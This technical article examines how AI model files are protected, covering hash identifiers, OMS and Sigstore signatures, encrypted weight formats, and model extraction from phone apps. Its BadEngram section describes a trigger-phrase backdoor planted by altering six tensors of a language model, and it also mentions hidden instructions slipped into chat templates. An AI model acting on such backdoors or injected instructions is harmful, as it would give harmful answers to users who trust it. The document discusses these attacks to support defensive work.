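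An attacker would need about 4.3 billion attempts on average to match a particular identifier, which an ordinary computer can manage. With this web interface, the attacker could skip those attempts by leaving the window unchanged, which was easier.

In early 2023, the web interface switched to hashing the whole file with SHA-256 and displaying the first ten hexadecimal digits. A change anywhere in the file now almost always changes the identifier. Ten digits allow about 1.1 trillion identifiers, which raises the number of files needed for a 50% chance of a collision to about 1.2 million. A determined attacker could still search for a file that matches the ten digits, so anyone checking a download for tampering should compare all 64.

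The developers kept the old identifier as another way to select a model, apparently for compatibility. Images made before the change have the old identifier in their saved settings, and the web interface can use it to find the matching model. The original version probably read such a small window mainly for speed, because hashing several gigabytes for every model would have slowed startup. The newer version reduces that delay by saving each full hash after calculating it once.

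## Detached signatures for model files

Comparing a model's SHA-256 hash with a published value reveals tampering only if the attacker could not change the published value too. A publisher can guard against this by signing the hashes. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), the main standard for this, puts the signature in a separate file next to the model. It works with every format and doesn't break existing software. However, few publishers seem to use it, and the usual loaders do not check the signature.

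OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing software in early April 2025, according to HiddenLayer, which helped develop it. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the signature format as a standard.

### Signing a list of files

A language model usually comes as a folder containing the weights, often split across several files, plus settings and a vocabulary. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that if a publisher signs each file separately, people can combine signed files that do not belong together. For example, an attacker could pair new weights with an old settings file, and every signature would still be valid.

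OMS instead signs a single list of all the files, called a manifest. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the signing software, describes the process:

1. The software calculates a hash of every file in the folder, using SHA-256 by default.
2. It writes each file's path and hash into the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them in one new file, such as `model.sig`.

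To verify the model, the software checks the manifest's signature, hashes the files on disk again and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. Verification fails if any file has been changed, removed or added. Red Hat demonstrated this by signing one of IBM's Granite models and then deleting `config.json`. Verification failed although the weights had not changed.

The manifest needs to tie each hash to a file name. The 2024 signing tool tensor-man, which uses a simpler format, joins the hashes into one string and signs only that string. Its signature file also lists the names, but the signature does not cover them, so an attacker might be able to swap the names of two files without invalidating the signature.

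OMS signatures leave out Git-related files by default, and signers can exclude others. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* gives `README.md` as an example. That file doesn't affect how the model behaves, but it often contains setup instructions, which the fake Privacy Filter repository on Hugging Face used to infect people's computers. If a publisher excludes the file, an attacker can rewrite it and the signature will still match.

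### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

A publisher can sign with an ordinary key pair and use the same keys for years. Users get the public key either by itself or in a certificate, which is a signed statement of who owns the key. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, warns in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that an attacker who obtains the secret key can sign malicious files with it.

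Sigstore, an open-source signing service, removes the need to guard a key for years. OMS uses it by default:

1. The publisher logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account.
2. The software creates a temporary key pair. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, confirms the login and issues a certificate that links the public key to the account. The certificate is valid for about ten minutes.
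3. The software signs the manifest and discards the secret key.
4. Sigstore records the event in Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones.

The certificate will have expired by the time most people download the model, but the time recorded in the log shows that the publisher signed the model while the certificate was valid.

| | Long-lived key | Sigstore |
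|---|---|---|
| What the publisher has to protect | The secret key | The login account |
| What the user has to know | The public key or certificate | The account name and login provider |
| Public record of each signature | None | Yes |
| What a thief can do | Sign until users stop trusting the key | Sign while in control of the account, leaving a record |

The public log helps only if someone checks it. Sigstore advises publishers to watch the log for signatures they did not make, but in October 2025 it was still developing a tool to do this for them. The log also publishes the signer's identity, which may be an email address. Organizations that want to avoid this can run a private copy of Sigstore.

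Sigstore's *model_signing* software has default settings for signing but none for verification, because "there are no sensible defaults that can be used". To verify a model, users must specify whose signature they expect, since an attacker can alter a model and validly sign it under their own name.

### The reason for a separate file

CoSAI rejected putting the signature inside the model file because developers would have to adapt an ever-growing number of formats. A separate signature file works the same way for every format and can cover a whole folder. CryptoTensors, the proposed encrypted format, puts a signature in the file's header, but this requires a new format.

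Old loaders ignore the separate signature file. Publishers can sign a model years after its release because they don't have to change any of its files.

A detached signature gives no protection if the loader ignores it. An attacker who replaces the weights can also delete `model.sig`, which makes the model look like any other unsigned model. To catch this, the user has to treat a missing signature as a failure. That is reasonable for a publisher known to sign everything, but on the Hugging Face Hub it would probably mean rejecting almost every model.

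PyTorch's restricted loader rejected only a minority of existing files, but even those rejections led some library maintainers to turn it off. Compatibility is therefore a good reason not to make loaders require signatures, although it does not explain why publishers leave new models unsigned.

Loaders also have no record of who should have signed a given model. A loader could store the signer's identity the first time and warn the user if the signer changes, much as SSH clients do with a server's key. This would protect later downloads but not the first one.

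### How long hashing takes

Signing the manifest takes almost no time because the manifest is short. The Sigstore project expects hashing to be the slowest part, and hashing time grows with model size. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which takes 70 seconds to hash at 2 gigabytes per second.

That speed is realistic for SHA-256 on a recent processor, because many processors have special instructions for it, but optimistic for some other hashes. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with about 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds, depending on the algorithm. If each parameter takes four bytes, that is only about 0.25 gigabytes per second, and the 140-gigabyte model would take between nine and ten minutes.

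A program cannot easily split the SHA-256 calculation for one file between processor cores, because each step depends on the one before. But OMS can hash several files at once, or divide large files into one-gigabyte pieces and hash those separately. Suppose the 140 gigabytes come in seven files of 20 gigabytes, roughly the size that Hugging Face recommends. Seven cores could hash them in ten seconds if the disk can read 14 gigabytes per second. If the disk reads only 7 gigabytes per second, hashing takes at least 20 seconds, however many cores the computer has.

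Gan and Ghodsi's own system, Sentry, hashes models on a GPU. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes the blocks in parallel, and then combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. The fastest version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as ordinary hashing on a CPU. The gain was smallest for SHA-256, which was already fast. The largest language model tested was GPT2-XL, so these results may not hold for today's largest models. Sentry's hash also differs from an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the file, so the publisher has to create the signature using the same method.

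A 70-second delay is minor for someone who has just downloaded a model, since downloading 140 gigabytes over a one-gigabit connection takes almost 19 minutes. It matters more for a company that starts many copies of a model each day, or for a program that reads only a few tensors from a large file. The delay can reasonably justify skipping the signature check on some loads, but hardly on all of them.

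### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA is the clearest example of routine signing. It has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The website marks them with a "Signed" badge, which shows that a signature exists but not that anyone has checked the user's copy. According to *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, NVIDIA has since extended the signature format to agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents.

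IBM also signs its Granite models. When it launched Granite 4.0 in October 2025, it announced that it had signed every released checkpoint. There is little public evidence that large developers of open-weight models other than NVIDIA and IBM routinely sign their models. CoSAI's guide has contributors from Google, Microsoft, IBM and other companies, but NVIDIA is its only example of a publisher that signs. The signing software was still labeled alpha in October 2025.

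No published survey seems to measure what share of models are signed. The share is probably tiny, because the Hugging Face Hub has more than three million public model repositories and does not require signatures. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes signing a complete release, with its settings and templates, as rare on open model hubs.

Automatic verification is also rare. `torch.load`, the safetensors library and llama.cpp do not appear to check for an OMS signature. Gan and Ghodsi wrote in 2025 that existing machine-learning systems had no authenticity checks.

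Even NVIDIA leaves verification to the user. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* covers models for NIM, the company's ready-made packages for running models. NIM automatically compares the checksums of the files it downloads, but it does not check the signature. To do that, the user has to:

- install two tools
- find the model's profile and version
- download the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate
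- run the check

These instructions tell the user to download the model separately, so the user verifies that copy and not necessarily the one NIM runs. The model, signature and certificate also all come from NVIDIA's NGC service, so an attacker who controlled the service could replace all three. Reusing a certificate saved from an earlier download would prevent this, provided that the saved certificate was genuine.

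### Published hashes and other people's signatures

Hugging Face displays a SHA-256 hash for each large file on the Hub. Users can compare it with the hash of their own copy to detect a damaged download, or to check a file they got from somewhere else. But if an attacker takes over a publisher's account and replaces the weights, the Hub will display the hash of the new weights.

If an attacker replaced a model file, the publisher's signature would reveal the change unless the attacker also had the signing key. This works best when the publisher keeps the key, or the account used for Sigstore, separate from the account that uploads the files.

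Signing a model does not fully protect users from a malicious or compromised hosting site. The site could remove the signature and hope that users don't notice. It could also offer an older version that the publisher signed, perhaps one with a known flaw, and the signature would still be valid. CoSAI's claim that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of such a site altering a model is therefore too strong.

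Users also need to check who signed a model. NVIDIA's verification instructions use Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as their example, but NVIDIA signed it. The signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but it doesn't show that the weights are the ones Meta released.

The same problem affects quantized models, where a third party usually makes the copy that people run. Liu and Tsai recommend that whoever converts a model sign a manifest of everything that went into the conversion: the original weights, quantization settings, calibration data and software build details. Others could then repeat the conversion and compare the results.

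The manifest has to identify the exact calibration file, which records how important each weight is. When Liu and Tsai tried to re-create one such file from the same text, none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original. Using their version changed 141 of the quantized model's 335 tensors. A description of how the converter made the file would therefore not be enough for an exact comparison.

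### What the BadEngram test shows

Google (2025) argued that signing could prevent most of the compromises in its diagram of how a model is built and distributed. *BadEngram* tested one of these compromises, a change to the weights after release.

The attack targeted Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, released in August 2026. The model looks up learned values in a large table while processing text. The attack did not change the table, but altered six tensors that control how the model uses it. These tensors contain about 0.019% of the model's parameters. On 115 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, the altered model gave harmful answers 47.8% of the time with a trigger phrase and 0.9% of the time without it.

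The verifier that rejected the altered checkpoint works much like OMS and also rejects models with missing or extra files. It listed the six tensors, and whole-file hashes would show only which files had changed, so it presumably also compares individual tensors. OMS cannot do that yet, although Sigstore mentions it as a possible addition.

The result was predictable, since changing a file changes its SHA-256 hash. The test used one original and one altered checkpoint, and the researchers did not try to get around the verifier. The test is more useful as a warning about partial checks. The attack did not touch the table, so a verifier that hashed only the table would have accepted the altered model, as would one that hashed everything except the model's memory components.

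Partial signing leaves similar gaps outside the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* describes a common practice of signing only some parts of a release, such as the weights, while people continue to edit the templates and settings. An attacker can then change a template without affecting the signature. A safetensors model usually keeps its chat template in a separate file, so an attacker could add the hidden instructions that Fogel and colleagues tested. Signing the whole folder and checking the signature before use would reveal the change.

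### Attacks before signing and after checking

A signature cannot reveal changes made before the publisher signed. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, the attackers inserted their code while SolarWinds was building its software, and the company then signed the result with its own key. CoSAI cites the attack as a case of leaked signing keys, but it is a better example of tampering before signing.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as possible after training, because a malicious employee could alter it before publication. It also considers it useful to sign again at publication. NVIDIA signs just before publishing, so its signature would be valid for a model that an insider had altered the day before. Signing earlier shortens the time an insider has to do this, but it does not help if the sabotage happened during training, as former colleagues allege in the ByteDance case.

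A stolen key causes a similar problem, because the thief's signatures pass the same check as the publisher's. The publisher can announce that a long-lived key is no longer valid, but users who miss the announcement may keep trusting it.

Files can also change after a successful check. Someone who verifies a model on Monday and loads it from a shared disk on Friday is trusting everyone who can write to that disk. CoSAI advises users to verify a model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it. This still leaves a short gap between the check and the loading, similar to the one Zaban and Shani exploited in Diffusers.

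Sentry closes most of this gap by hashing the weights after they reach the graphics processor's memory, so it checks the same copy the model will use. However, a malicious pickle file would already have run its code by then. Sentry's hash covers only the tensors, so it would not detect a changed chat template. Sentry is therefore better suited to safetensors files, combined with an ordinary signature check for the rest of the folder.

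## Encrypted weight files

Encrypting a model file restricts reading it to people with the key, which signing does not do. The safetensors, GGUF, PyTorch checkpoint and ONNX formats define no way to encrypt weights, so anyone who obtains such a file can read everything in it. `torch.save` writes ZIP archives, a format that allows encrypted entries, but it has no option to create them.

Model file formats likely lack default encryption because developers designed them for sharing models, and a format cannot encrypt by default unless someone decides who holds the keys. Compatibility is probably not the main reason, since old software could not use an encrypted model without the key anyway.

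### Which weights need to be secret

Encryption would do nothing for openly published weights, since the publisher would have to give everyone the key. People who download an open model need a hash or signature instead.

Secrecy matters when a company has to put a proprietary model on machines it does not control, such as a hospital's servers or a customer's phone. *CryptoTensors*, which proposed an encrypted version of safetensors in December 2025, gives the example of models fine-tuned on medical, legal or financial data, which may be as sensitive as the data itself. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) write in *Mind Your Weight(s)* that a competitor with a stolen model saves the cost of developing one.

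A copy of a model also helps people find inputs that fool it. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) extracted the models that Apple ships with its operating systems, including one that sorts text messages in India. Inserting invisible characters into 20 test messages changed how the model classified 13 of them. Having a copy let the researchers try as many variations as they liked without sending any messages.

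### A separate key for each tensor

Encrypting a whole safetensors file would hide its header, so the CryptoTensors format leaves the header readable and encrypts the tensors one by one. To save a model, the software does the following:

1. It generates a random key for each tensor and encrypts the tensor's numbers with that key.
2. It encrypts each of these keys with a single master key, a step called wrapping.
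3. It stores the wrapped keys in the header's `__metadata__` entry.
4. It signs the header and stores the signature there too.

The paper's tests used AES-GCM, a standard encryption method that keeps the encrypted data exactly as long as the original, so every tensor keeps its size and its place in the data. AES-GCM also produces a short tag that reveals any change to the encrypted data. It needs a nonce, a number that must never repeat with the same key. If two tensors shared a key and a nonce, someone could combine their encrypted versions to cancel out the encryption and expose how the tensors differ. Giving each tensor its own key avoids this.

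A program can still load one tensor without decrypting the others. Loading part of a tensor takes more work than before, because the tag covers the whole tensor and the program has to process all of it to verify any part. Memory mapping also loses much of its benefit, because the file on disk holds only encrypted numbers and the program needs a decrypted copy in memory.

### Who gets the master key

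The file contains the wrapped keys but not the master key. Its header says where to find that key, which may be in a local file, at a web address or with a key broker, a server that decides who may have it. Loading works like this:

1. The loader looks in the header for encryption details. If there are none, it treats the file as ordinary safetensors.
2. It fetches the key for checking the signature and verifies the header.
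3. It evaluates the local policy, a set of rules in the header about the machine on which the model may run.
4. It asks the broker for the master key, sending the header and information about the machine. The broker verifies the header and applies a second set of rules, the remote policy.
5. It decrypts each tensor when the program first uses it, and keeps the result in memory.

The threat model assumes an attacker who has the complete file but no key. The paper also assumes a trustworthy broker and leaves key distribution out of scope, which is arguably the hardest part of the problem.

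The local policy offers little protection against a dishonest customer, who controls the machine and can modify the loader to skip the policy check. The remote policy is stronger because the broker can withhold the key. But ordinary software can send the broker false information about the machine. Once the broker has released the key, a customer may also be able to save it and keep using the model after the license ends.

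### What an unmodified loader can do

The header still exposes tensor names, shapes and number types, along with the policies and the locations of the keys. Names and shapes usually reveal how many layers a model has and how large they are. This matters little for a fine-tuned version of a public model, but a company with a new architecture might want to hide these details.

An ordinary safetensors loader can open an encrypted file because the file's structure is still valid. If the original file held the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, the loader would return four meaningless numbers without a warning. A model loaded this way would produce nonsense, and the user might not realize why. Existing software that only lists or indexes tensors therefore still works, but software that can't decrypt the weights can't run the model correctly.

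Users can make existing programs decrypt these files by replacing the safetensors library. The installation instructions for CryptoTensors, a Python package based on the paper, call for uninstalling Hugging Face's version and installing a substitute with the same name. Every machine that runs the model needs the substitute, which then handles ordinary safetensors files too. The package's latest release, CryptoTensors (2026), dates from March 2, and its version number, 0.2.3, suggests the software is still at an early stage.

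### What the signature covers

The signed header includes the tag for each encrypted tensor, so if an outsider changes even one bit of an encrypted tensor, loading it with the right software produces an error. But this protection has some gaps.

Publishers can choose to encrypt only some of the tensors. The paper describes no tag or hash for the unencrypted tensors, so an attacker could apparently change them without invalidating the signature.

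The tags also don't protect customers from each other. AES-GCM tags stop people who lack the key from altering data undetected, but someone who has the key can construct different data with the same tag. A customer could alter the weights and pass the file to another customer with the publisher's signature still valid. Putting a SHA-256 hash of every tensor in the signed header would fix both problems.

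An attacker could also replace the encrypted file with an ordinary safetensors file, which the loader accepts without checking a signature. Tensorizer, a format from the cloud company CoreWeave that can also encrypt weights, handles this better because it rejects unencrypted tensors if a program asks for decryption. But unlike CryptoTensors, it does not authenticate the tensors' names and shapes.

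Finally, the header itself contains the location of the key for checking the signature, so an attacker could sign a different header that points to their own key.

### The cost in space and time

Encryption adds almost nothing to a file's size. Suppose a 140-gigabyte model has 1,000 tensors, each with a 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag:

1,000 × (12 + 16) bytes = 28,000 bytes, or 28 kB

That is 0.00002% of the file. CryptoTensors adds more, about 0.25 kB per tensor, because it also stores a wrapped key with its own nonce and tag. Together these take 88 bytes, or 124 characters written as text, and labels probably account for most of the rest. For 1,000 tensors, the total would be only about 250 kB.

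Loading takes noticeably longer. *CryptoTensors* reports tests with six Qwen3 language models in Transformers and vLLM. The loading times in seconds for three of them were:

| Model | Transformers, plain | Transformers, encrypted | vLLM, plain | vLLM, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6 | 25.6 | 1.7 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.2 | 107.7 | 7.6 | 111.9 |

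The paper gives an average slowdown of about 8 times for vLLM, but its measurements range from 6 to 20 times and average 13. After loading, the encrypted models ran at nearly the same speed as the unencrypted ones.

These ratios probably overstate the slowdown a user would notice when first loading a model. The test server stored its models on a hard disk, which could not read the 16 gigabytes of Qwen3-8B in 1.7 seconds, so the operating system must already have had the files in memory. Reading them from the disk would have added the same long wait to both versions.

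Decryption is fast. For a tensor of about 300 megabytes, it took 0.06 of the 0.41 seconds needed for loading, and the software spent nearly all the rest copying data. At that rate, decrypting a 140-gigabyte model would take about 25 seconds. Because of the copying, loading the tensor also briefly required almost 900 megabytes of memory. The developers plan to remove unnecessary copies.

Encrypting fewer tensors saves time too. When the researchers encrypted a random 10% of Qwen3-8B's tensors, saving the model took only about 5% longer than saving it unencrypted. They suggest that companies could encrypt just the parts they have fine-tuned, but they did not test how well this protects a model. A thief might replace the encrypted tensors with the public ones from the original model and get a model that works fairly well but lacks the benefit of the fine-tuning.

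File size is no obstacle to encrypting models, and faster software could probably remove much of the delay. The harder problems are getting keys to the right people and persuading loader developers to support encryption.

### Encryption outside the format

Companies can encrypt the disk that holds a model or the connection that transfers it, and neither requires a new file format. Disk encryption protects the weights if someone steals a drive or a computer that is switched off. Once an authorized user unlocks the disk, any program with permission to open the file can read the unencrypted weights. Encrypted transfers stop outsiders from copying a model on its way to a customer, but the customer receives a readable file.

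Apple has a more complete system for encrypting models inside apps. Core ML, its framework for running models on Apple devices, has supported encryption since 2020, when Apple introduced the feature in *Use model deployment and security with Core ML*. Encryption is off by default, and developers turn it on by adding a compiler flag and the location of a key file, according to Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App*.

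Apple can manage the encryption keys because it controls the operating system, the development tools and the key server. *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* (Pastuszak, 2026) examines how this works. The development tools encrypt the model with AES-128, and the app downloads the key from Apple when it first starts. FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, handles the key and decrypts the model.

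Pastuszak could not extract the key because Apple had heavily obfuscated that part of the software, so he attached a debugger to the running app and called the model with his own inputs. This let him use someone else's encrypted model without obtaining the weights.

An app that relies on a key server can also fail when it cannot fetch the key. In July 2025, a development team reported that none of its users could load its encrypted model, because their devices could not fetch the key from Apple. Loading worked again the next day. A company that runs its own key broker would have to prevent such failures itself.

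Samsung has a similar system for its phones. According to Samsung Knox's *Securing ML models*, each protected model comes with an encrypted key and a policy, and only apps that match a rule in the policy file can use the model. An authentication code prevents anyone from changing the details that link a model to its policy.

### Unprotected models in phone apps

Many app developers have not encrypted their models. Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 popular or recent Android apps from US and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) did not encrypt their models at all.

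The researchers identified encrypted files by their entropy, a measure of how random the bytes look. Encrypted models scored close to the maximum of 8 bits per byte, while unencrypted ones typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. This is a reasonable test, but it only shows that a file looks encrypted, not that the app keeps the key safe.

The 41% figure is now mainly of historical interest, since phone apps have changed a great deal since 2020 and the study did not cover iPhones. Researchers still cite it, for example in *NeuroDeX* (2025). *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2024) examined a much larger sample of 56,682 Android AI apps and also concluded that developers need to protect their models better.

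The most recent figures cover Apple's own models rather than those in other companies' apps. Agyemang and colleagues found readable weights in 368 of 1,137 model files from Apple's operating systems. The other two-thirds are not necessarily encrypted, because the researchers' scan could not interpret many of the files. The total also includes copies of the same model from different devices.

Some of the 368 are also doubtful. The scan sampled each block of data and checked whether the sample looked like plausible weights. In 43 of the 281 blocks that passed, every number in the sample was the same, so those samples may have been empty space. These 43 blocks made up more than half of the 370 megabytes that the researchers counted as readable.

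Apple may see little need to keep these models secret, since many do simple jobs such as predicting when to charge a battery, but changes to them could matter more. On a jailbroken virtual iPhone, one with Apple's restrictions removed, the researchers altered 16 bytes of a model that helps choose suggestions. The model's answer changed for seven of eight test inputs, and the researchers saw no check of the weights during loading. A normal iPhone prevents this by storing these models on a read-only part of the disk.

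### Weights in memory

A processor needs the actual weights to run a model, so the software has to decrypt them first. Anyone who controls the computer can then try to copy them from memory. Sun and colleagues did this by running apps with encrypted models on their own phone and searching its memory for the decrypted models. They tried only 29 apps and succeeded with 66% of them. Some developers had encrypted their models several times, which did not help because the app had to undo every layer before using the model.

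Later tools have automated much of this work. DeMistify, for example, extracts models from apps and reuses the apps' own code to run them. *NeuroDeX* reports that DeMistify ran 82.73% of the models successfully. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, point out that such attacks are practical because the thief can use their own phone instead of breaking into someone else's. Unusual encryption or custom software makes extraction harder, but the weights still have to be in memory.

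Homomorphic encryption would avoid this by letting a computer calculate with encrypted numbers directly, but it is still far too slow for large models. According to *CryptoTensors*, one pass through a model with about 100 million parameters takes several minutes, and a language model needs a pass for each token it generates.

Confidential computing is a more practical option. The processor runs the model in an isolated area whose memory cannot be read by other software, including the operating system and the cloud provider's tools. Large models run mostly on data-center graphics processors, and some of these support it too.

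The hardware can also sign a statement of which software is running in the isolated area, a process called remote attestation. A key broker can require this statement before it releases the master key. This would prevent a dishonest customer from sending false information about the machine or running a modified loader that saves the key. CryptoTensors policies can use these statements, but the format does not require them. Without the hardware, the format stops protecting the weights once they are in memory.

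Confidential computing requires suitable hardware and trust in its manufacturer. A bug in the software inside the isolated area can still leak the weights, and attackers with physical access to the machine may find ways to bypass the isolation.

Phones have isolated areas as well, but these are often too small or slow for a whole model, so some systems run only part of the model there and the rest on the ordinary processor with disguised weights. *Amulet* (2025) is one attempt to make protected models run faster on such devices.

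Disguising the weights is risky if the model was fine-tuned from a public one. Huang and colleagues describe an attack called ArrowMatch, which compares the disguised weights with the public model's weights. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so an attacker can match the disguised weights to the public ones and recover the private model.
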